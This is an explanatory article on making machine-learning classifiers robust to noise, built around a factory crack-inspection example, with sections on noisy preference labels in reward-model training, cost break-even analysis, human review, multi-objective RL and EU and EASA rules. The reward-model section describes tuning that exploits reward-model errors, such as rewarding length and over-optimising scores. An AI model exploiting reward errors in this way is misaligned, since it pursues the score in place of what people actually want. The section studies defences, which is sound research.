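Liu calls two kinds of noise incompatible if training for one reduces robustness to the other, and gives examples from quantum classifiers. The earlier formula relating accuracy and stability also applies to two kinds of noise. If the two noises lead a two-class classifier to different answers on more than half of all inputs, every gain in accuracy under one lowers accuracy under the other. Few ordinary disturbances would reverse most of a classifier's predictions. In the two-sensor example, most predictions are the same under dust and vibration, and the harm comes from the change in weights.

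Training the linear classifier on both dust and vibration doesn't solve the problem. Its lowest worst-case error across the two conditions is 16.6%, which it reaches with equal weights. A more flexible model could detect which sensor was noisy and rely on the other, cutting the error to about 2% in either condition. It would need examples of both conditions, and it would adapt to the noise rather than tolerate it with fixed weights.

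Heavy corruption can also create label noise. If simulated dust covers a crack, the training image is still labeled "defective" but shows no defect, and the classifier learns to reject dusty housings that are sound. Someone needs to check that defects are still visible in the corrupted images.

### Learning from noisy rewards and preferences

Noise can also corrupt the reward measurements that a system uses to learn by trial. Choromanski, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Blackbox Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots whose control program makes small changes to its settings, measures the reward after each one, and estimates which direction of change improves the reward. A few wildly wrong measurements can ruin this estimate if it is fitted by least squares. They instead minimised absolute errors, which works much like taking a median, and proved that the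 estimate stays accurate even if up to 23% of the measurements are arbitrarily wrong.

Developers of language models often have only comparisons. People read two responses and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices. The developers then tune the language model to produce responses with high scores. The standard formula for the chance that people prefer response A to response B is

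P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If a share ε of the choices are recorded backwards, a response whose true preference rate is P has an observed rate of ε + (1 − 2ε)P. A reward model fitted to these choices underestimates the gap between the two responses' scores.

| True gap in score | Learned gap, 20% of choices flipped | Learned gap, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.22 | 0.37 |
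| 6 | 1.38 | 0.40 |

The better response still gets the higher score, but the largest score gaps shrink the most. With 20% of comparisons flipped, a disastrous response looks hardly worse than a poor one when people compare each with the same good response. Noise also makes a small set of comparisons less informative. If a fraction ε of comparisons is flipped, identifying the better of two closely matched responses with the same confidence takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The multiple is larger for pairs with a clear winner, though those need fewer comparisons to begin with.

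Tuning then exposes the reward model to the optimiser's curse. Suppose the true quality of responses has a standard deviation of 1, and a program picks the highest-scoring of 16 responses. With perfect scores, the chosen response is 1.77 above average in true quality. If the scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2, it is only 0.79 above average, although its score is 3.95 above average. Real tuning can even lower the true quality, because it leads towards unusual responses, and the reward model learned from few comparisons of those.

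One defence is a corrected loss, which for each comparison uses

[(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice] / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over the random flips, the corrected loss equals the loss on the correct choices. Sayak Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied the idea to preference tuning in 2024 and proved an error bound that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the fraction of choices flipped. The multipliers on the recorded choice and its reverse are 1.33 and −0.33 when 20% of choices are flipped, and 3 and −2 at 40%, so the correction amplifies chance variation most when the data are least reliable. It also requires the designer to know ε and assumes that every comparison is equally likely to be wrong, although people are more likely to be inconsistent about difficult questions than easy ones.

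Another approach is to use an ensemble of reward models and be cautious when their scores disagree. Suppose three models score one response 8, 8 and 7, and another 12, 9 and 3. The second has the higher average, but a cautious rule that uses the lowest score chooses the first. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues tested rules of this kind in a simulation where 25% of the preference labels were wrong. When used to choose the best of many responses, the cautious rules almost eliminated the decline in true quality caused by optimizing the score too far. In reinforcement learning they reduced the decline, and combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model prevented it.

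The KL penalty for departing from the original model limits how much a scoring error can change the tuned model. If β is the penalty's strength and r is a response's score, the best tuned model multiplies the original probability of that response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. Overrating a response by 2 points makes it 7.4 times too likely when β is 1, but only 1.6 times when β is 4. A stronger penalty also holds back real improvements, so the tuned model keeps more of the original's faults as well as its strengths.

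None of these defences detects a preference that nearly everyone shares for the wrong reason. If people tend to choose longer responses regardless of quality, every reward model in the ensemble will learn to reward length, and their agreement will look like confidence. In 2023, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward errors but didn't eliminate it, because the models made similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage of training.

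These experiments used much smaller models than today's, so the size of the benefits may have changed. But adding more reward models trained on the same choices still can't reveal a bias in those choices. A small set of careful judgments can reveal it, and the 2026 results of Driss and colleagues described earlier suggest that such a set can also show how much weight each noisier source deserves. Some disagreement reflects real differences in preference rather than error. If 60% of people prefer a brief answer and 40% a detailed one, a corrected loss that treats the minority as mistaken will make the model more certain that the brief answer is better.

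## How can a designer decide how much robustness to buy?

A designer can compare how much worse a robust design does in familiar conditions with how much better it does in unfamiliar ones, then estimate how often unfamiliar conditions occur. The right amount of robustness can depend heavily on that estimate and on how much harm a failure would do. Better data, a cleaner sensor or a human reviewer may also give the same protection for less than a more robust model.

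### The break-even point

Suppose the factory has narrowed its choice to two new classifiers. The costs below are invented and are in euros per 100 housings. A housing is unfamiliar if the training data contain nothing like it.

| | Familiar housings | Unfamiliar housings |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal design | 10 | 40 |
| Robust design | 12 | 16 |

If a share p of housings is unfamiliar, the average costs are

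nominal: 10(1 − p) + 40p = 10 + 30p

robust: 12(1 − p) + 16p = 12 + 4p

These are equal when 26p = 2, so the robust design is cheaper once p exceeds 2/26, or about 7.7%.

The factory's log of 1,000 housings gave a Good–Turing estimate of 8% for the share of housings whose type is not in the log. At that share, the robust design is 8 cents cheaper, at 12.32 against 12.40 for the nominal one. Suppose the factory extends the log to 10,000 housings, and 150 of them are the only one of their type. The estimate falls to 1.5%, and the nominal design becomes cheaper, at 10.45 against 12.06. This holds only if the factory retrains both classifiers on the new images, because otherwise the newly logged types are still missing from their training data.

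The first estimate could easily have been wrong by 2.5 percentage points. If the true share were 5.5%, the nominal design would be cheaper by 0.57 euros, and if it were 10.5%, the robust design would be cheaper by 0.73 euros. The factory is likely to choose the wrong design when the true share is near the break-even point, but the mistake costs little there.

The cost of failure can matter more. In general,

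break-even share = extra cost when familiar / (extra cost when familiar + saving when unfamiliar)

The next table changes only what the nominal design costs on unfamiliar housings.

| Nominal design's cost when unfamiliar | Break-even share | Cheaper at 8% | Cheaper at 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | Nominal | Nominal |
| 40 | 7.7% | Robust, barely | Nominal |
| 100 | 2.3% | Robust | Nominal |
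| 400 | 0.5% | Robust | Robust |

At a share of 1.5%, the robust design becomes cheaper once a missed crack costs more than about 147 euros. The factory may be less sure of this cost than of the share, because a missed crack in a garden pump might mean a refund, while one in a hospital ventilator could kill someone. The average cost is also a poor guide for a company that a single recall could bankrupt.

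The break-even share also determines how much evidence the factory needs. If it checks 38 randomly chosen housings and none is unfamiliar, it can be 95% confident that the share is below 7.7%. If the nominal design's failures cost 400 euros, the factory would have to check 577 housings.

### Cheaper ways to get the same protection

The table compares the two designs with some alternatives when 8% of housings are unfamiliar. It assumes that inspection by a person costs 25 euros per 100 housings, including the person's mistakes. It leaves out one-time expenses such as buying a window blind or collecting data.

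| Option | Average cost per 100 housings |
|---|---|
| Nominal design | 12.40 |
| Robust design | 12.32 |
| Nominal design, with a blind that halves the unfamiliar share | 11.20 |
| Nominal design, after new data cut the unfamiliar share to 1.5% | 10.45 |
| Nominal design, with people inspecting every unfamiliar housing and no others | 11.20 |
| Nominal design, with people inspecting 80% of unfamiliar housings and 5% of familiar ones | 12.13 |
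| The same, but with people inspecting 10% of familiar ones | 12.82 |

New data help mainly by making unfamiliar housings familiar. If the factory makes a million housings a year, cutting the share of unfamiliar ones from 8% to 1.5% saves about 18,700 euros a year. Learning the true share without reducing it saves much less. If the share is equally likely to be 5.5% or 10.5%, knowing which would save 2,850 euros a year on average.

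But random collection yields fewer unfamiliar housings as coverage improves. When 8% of housings are unfamiliar, 625 random photographs include about 50 unfamiliar ones, but at 1.5% they include about nine. The factory would do better to photograph housings from the new mould, or existing housings under glare.

Correcting labels lowers the cost of both designs. If the mistake about hairline cracks accounts for 2 euros of every cost in the first table, correcting it saves 2 euros whichever design the factory uses. That saving is larger than the difference between the designs at either 8% or 1.5%, and it leaves the break-even point unchanged.

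Restricting where the classifier operates works well when people can recognise the difficult conditions without its help, but it can't catch a defect that nobody expects. A light meter can detect glare and a mould number can identify castings from a new mould, so the factory could send those housings to a person. If this caught every unfamiliar housing, it would cost less than the robust design as long as manual inspection cost under 39 euros per 100 housings.

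For those cases, the classifier can abstain when its prediction seems unreliable. Whether this saves money depends mostly on false alarms, because familiar housings outnumber unfamiliar ones by more than 11 to 1. Sending one more percentage point of familiar housings to a person costs 0.14 euros, while catching one more percentage point of unfamiliar ones saves 0.012 euros. This calculation slightly overstates the cost of false alarms, since the familiar housings that a classifier flags are probably the ones it classifies least accurately.

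The reviewers also have to be able to do the job. If 80% of unfamiliar housings and 5% of familiar ones are flagged, people would inspect 110,000 housings a year. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own, and expects workable arrangements for training, alerts, override and recovery. In this factory, reviewers would need to learn to recognise hairline cracks.

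### Which predictions should a person review?

To abstain well, a classifier needs a reliability measure that gives low scores to its mistakes. *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (Detavernier and De Bock, March 2026) compared two kinds of measure. Uncertainty measures estimate how much doubt there is about a prediction, while robustness measures quantify how much error in the classifier's model of the data the prediction could withstand without changing.

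Their global robustness measure replaces a share ε of the classifier's probability distribution with any other distribution. Let Δ be the difference between the probability that a housing is good and has the observed features and the probability that it is defective and has them. The most damaging replacement puts all its weight on the losing verdict with exactly those features. The verdict changes once ε exceeds (1 − ε)Δ, so the largest share it can withstand is

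ε = Δ / (1 + Δ)

Suppose that, according to the classifier, 3% of all housings have a certain set of features and are good, while 1% have the same features and are defective. For a rarer set of features, the figures are 0.03% and 0.01%. In both cases the classifier gives a 75% probability that the housing is good, but the verdict on the common type holds up to an ε of about 2%, and the verdict on the rare type only up to 0.02%. A measure based on the 75% alone would rate the two verdicts as equally robust.

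A local version changes each of the model's parameters separately and keeps its structure. Detavernier and De Bock tested both versions and six uncertainty measures on 14 public datasets of 148 to 3,000 rows each. They rejected predictions one at a time, starting with the least reliable, and averaged the accuracy of the remaining predictions over all rejection rates. For example, if one of four predictions is wrong, the score is 94% when it is rejected first and 48% when it is rejected last.

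They also trained naive Bayes, a simple classifier, on only 50 examples, with each feature value having a 20% chance of being replaced by a wrong one. In the last row below, total uncertainty is based on the predictions of ten models trained on resampled data.

| Naive Bayes results | Standard training data | 50 examples, 20% corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness scored highest | 6 datasets | 9 datasets |
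| Global robustness scored highest | 0 datasets | 1 dataset |
| An uncertainty measure scored highest | 8 datasets | 4 datasets |
| Local robustness minus total uncertainty, average score | −1.0 points | +0.8 points |

The results support using local robustness when data are scarce and noisy, but the advantage is small and inconsistent. In the harder setting, it scored between 4.2 points below and 3.5 points above total uncertainty. The increase from six wins to nine across 14 datasets is also modest. With a more flexible classifier and standard training data, local robustness scored highest on seven datasets.

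Detavernier and De Bock tested only tables with discrete features and leave image classifiers to future work. The corruption in their tests also affected the training data, whereas a dirty lens can corrupt the images a classifier sees in use. They found that combining robustness and uncertainty measures could help. For naive Bayes, ranking predictions by a mixture of local robustness and uncertainty beat ranking by either alone on four datasets, and a mixture of global robustness and uncertainty did so on eight.

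### Stating which goal comes first

The break-even calculation combines robustness and nominal performance into one average. A designer could instead set a limit on failure, or rank the goals. To see how the choice of rule matters, suppose the factory has four designs.

| Design | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 10 | 40 |
| Middle | 11 | 30 |
| Robust | 12 | 16 |
| Cautious | 20 | 15 |

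A designer can choose the design with the lowest weighted sum of costs on familiar and unfamiliar housings, using a weight for unfamiliar ones such as their expected share. The Middle design never has the lowest sum, because it beats Nominal only at weights above 9.1% and Robust only at weights below 6.7%. That is a drawback only if the designer wants something other than the lowest average. Moving from Robust to Cautious adds 8 euros on familiar housings and saves 1 euro on unfamiliar ones, so it lowers the weighted sum only when the weight exceeds 89%.

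A designer can set a hard floor on worst-case performance, which here means a ceiling on worst-case cost, and exclude every design that fails to meet it. With a ceiling of 30, the factory would choose Middle, the remaining design with the lowest cost on familiar housings. With a ceiling of 15, it would have to choose Cautious, and with 14, no design would qualify. A floor makes sense when a safety requirement fixes what is acceptable, but the designer needs some idea of what is achievable.

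A designer who ranks the goals does not need to know this in advance. The designer first finds the best result for the most important goal, then allows a limited loss on it to improve the next. If performance on familiar housings comes first, allowing a loss of 1 euro selects Middle and allowing 2 euros selects Robust. If robustness comes first, allowing no loss selects Cautious and allowing 1 euro selects Robust. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a traveller who accepts a journey up to 20% slower than the fastest.

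Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to systems that learn by trial and reward. One of their methods chooses each action as follows:

1. Estimate the value of every action for each goal.
2. Keep the actions whose value for the first goal is within a tolerance τ of the best.
3. Among those, keep the actions within τ of the best for the next goal, and continue down the list.

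The method provably finds the correct ranked solution if the tolerance at each decision, τ, is smaller than the smallest difference between any two actions' values. A designer usually can't know that difference beforehand. For any larger τ, the eventual loss on the first goal is at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. If τ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, the limit is 50, so a small tolerance at each decision can permit a large loss overall.

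Another method from Skalse and colleagues applies the tolerance to total performance, maximising the second goal while keeping the first within τ of the best result found. It uses a weighted sum of the two goals but raises the weight on the first whenever performance on it drops below the limit, so the designer doesn't have to guess the weights. Their guarantee covers only the behaviour that training eventually reaches, not safety during training.

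Jarne Ornia and colleagues used this second method to make robustness the lower-ranked goal. They trained agents to cross small simulated grids without touching lava or moving obstacles, and aimed to keep at least 99% of the reward achievable without noise. They trained some agents to tolerate uniform noise in their observations and others to tolerate bell-shaped (normal) noise, then tested every agent under both types. The table gives the median reward from ten training runs.

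| Task and noise in use | Ordinary training | Trained for uniform noise | Trained for normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lava, none | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Lava, uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Lava, normal | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Obstacles, none | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Obstacles, uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Obstacles, normal | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The agents became much more robust with little loss of reward, although the loss on the lava task was about 2%, above the 1% target. Under normal noise, agents trained for uniform noise did at least as well as agents trained for normal noise. Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest assuming uniform noise when a designer knows nothing about the real noise. Their grids are much simpler than a production line, where dust and glare have a definite structure.

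### Choosing an uncertainty set from few unusual cases

A designer can often measure how much conditions vary without any examples of failure. The factory could record the peak glare each day with a light meter, which requires no labels and no defective housings. If all days are alike, each of 31 days is equally likely to have the highest peak. So after 30 days of readings, the chance that the next day exceeds them all is 1/31, or about 3%. Reducing this chance to 1% takes 99 days of readings.

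The chances add up across different disturbances. If the factory measures five of them for 30 days, the chance that at least one exceeds its recorded range the next day could be as high as 5/31, or 16%. A range recorded in winter could also be far too narrow for June. Engineers can use what they know about the sun's angle or machine wear to extend the range.

The set should include combinations that can occur together, such as dust and glare, but not every extreme at once unless a common cause could produce them all. The factory can try sets of several sizes and apply the break-even calculation to each enlargement. If covering slightly stronger glare adds 1 euro to the cost of each familiar housing and saves 20 euros on each housing in the added range, it pays only if more than 1/21, or 4.8%, of housings fall in that range.

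### Keeping the test conditions out of tuning

The factory also needs a validation set for choosing between designs and a separate test set for judging the final choice. Random splits are risky when there are few unusual cases. If photographs of one cracked housing appear in both training and validation data, the classifier can score well by recognising the housing rather than the crack. The factory should keep all images of a housing in the same set and hold back whole conditions, for example by tuning on dust and glare and testing on vibration.

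If a validation set deliberately includes many unusual cases, its average cost is a misleading estimate of the cost in use. When half the housings in the set are unfamiliar, the original nominal design costs 25 euros on average and the robust one 14. But if only 1.5% of housings in use are unfamiliar, the nominal design is cheaper. The factory should therefore calculate the costs for familiar and unfamiliar housings separately and weight them by their expected shares in use.

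A few cases can show which design is better, though not by how much. Suppose the two designs disagree on seven of 20 unusual housings, and the robust design is right on six of those seven. If the designs were equally good, the chance of a result at least that favourable to the robust one would be 8/128, or about 6%.

That evidence loses its value if the factory also used those housings to tune the design. Suppose the factory tries ten versions of a classifier on five cracked housings, and each version has an independent 50% chance of catching each crack. There is a 27% chance that at least one version catches all five, so the factory might report a perfect record for a classifier that misses half of all cracks.

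Detavernier and De Bock avoided this mistake when they combined their reliability measures. They chose the mixture using only training data, and reported the best mixture for the test data just for comparison. On one dataset of student results, tuning on the training data put all the weight on uncertainty, while the best mixture for the test data put 99% of the weight on local robustness. Reporting the second mixture's score as the method's performance would have relied on information that no user would have. In the earlier experiment on coloured digits, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise found that an apparent gain of nearly 12 points vanished without access to test-domain images.

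The same problem arises with simulated disturbances. If the factory trains and tests on the same artificial dust, a good score shows only that the classifier can handle that simulation. A better test uses images with real dust, and the factory should run it only after the design is final. If a poor result leads to changes, those images become validation data and the factory needs new ones for the next test.

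### What regulators require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, for example with backup or fail-safe plans. The article sets no numerical threshold, so providers must decide and justify how much robustness is appropriate. An inspection classifier for ordinary pumps may not be high-risk, since that category covers listed uses such as hiring, and certain safety components of regulated products.

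These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready, so the European Commission proposed tying the date to the availability of standards and other support. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, 2 August 2028.

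Aviation guidance from EASA is more specific about the evidence. EASA expects developers to declare the conditions a system will operate in, which amounts to publishing an uncertainty set. They should then show that their data represent those conditions, test robustness in normal, abnormal and edge cases, and monitor for drift after deployment. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how much people rely on the system. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone independently checks all its output.

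Most of this is still guidance or draft regulation. EASA has proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the AI Act that contains Article 15. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) said that a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, but it had not appeared by the time of AVweb's report. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set June 2026 as the target for publishing their own guidelines on machine learning in aircraft systems (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025).
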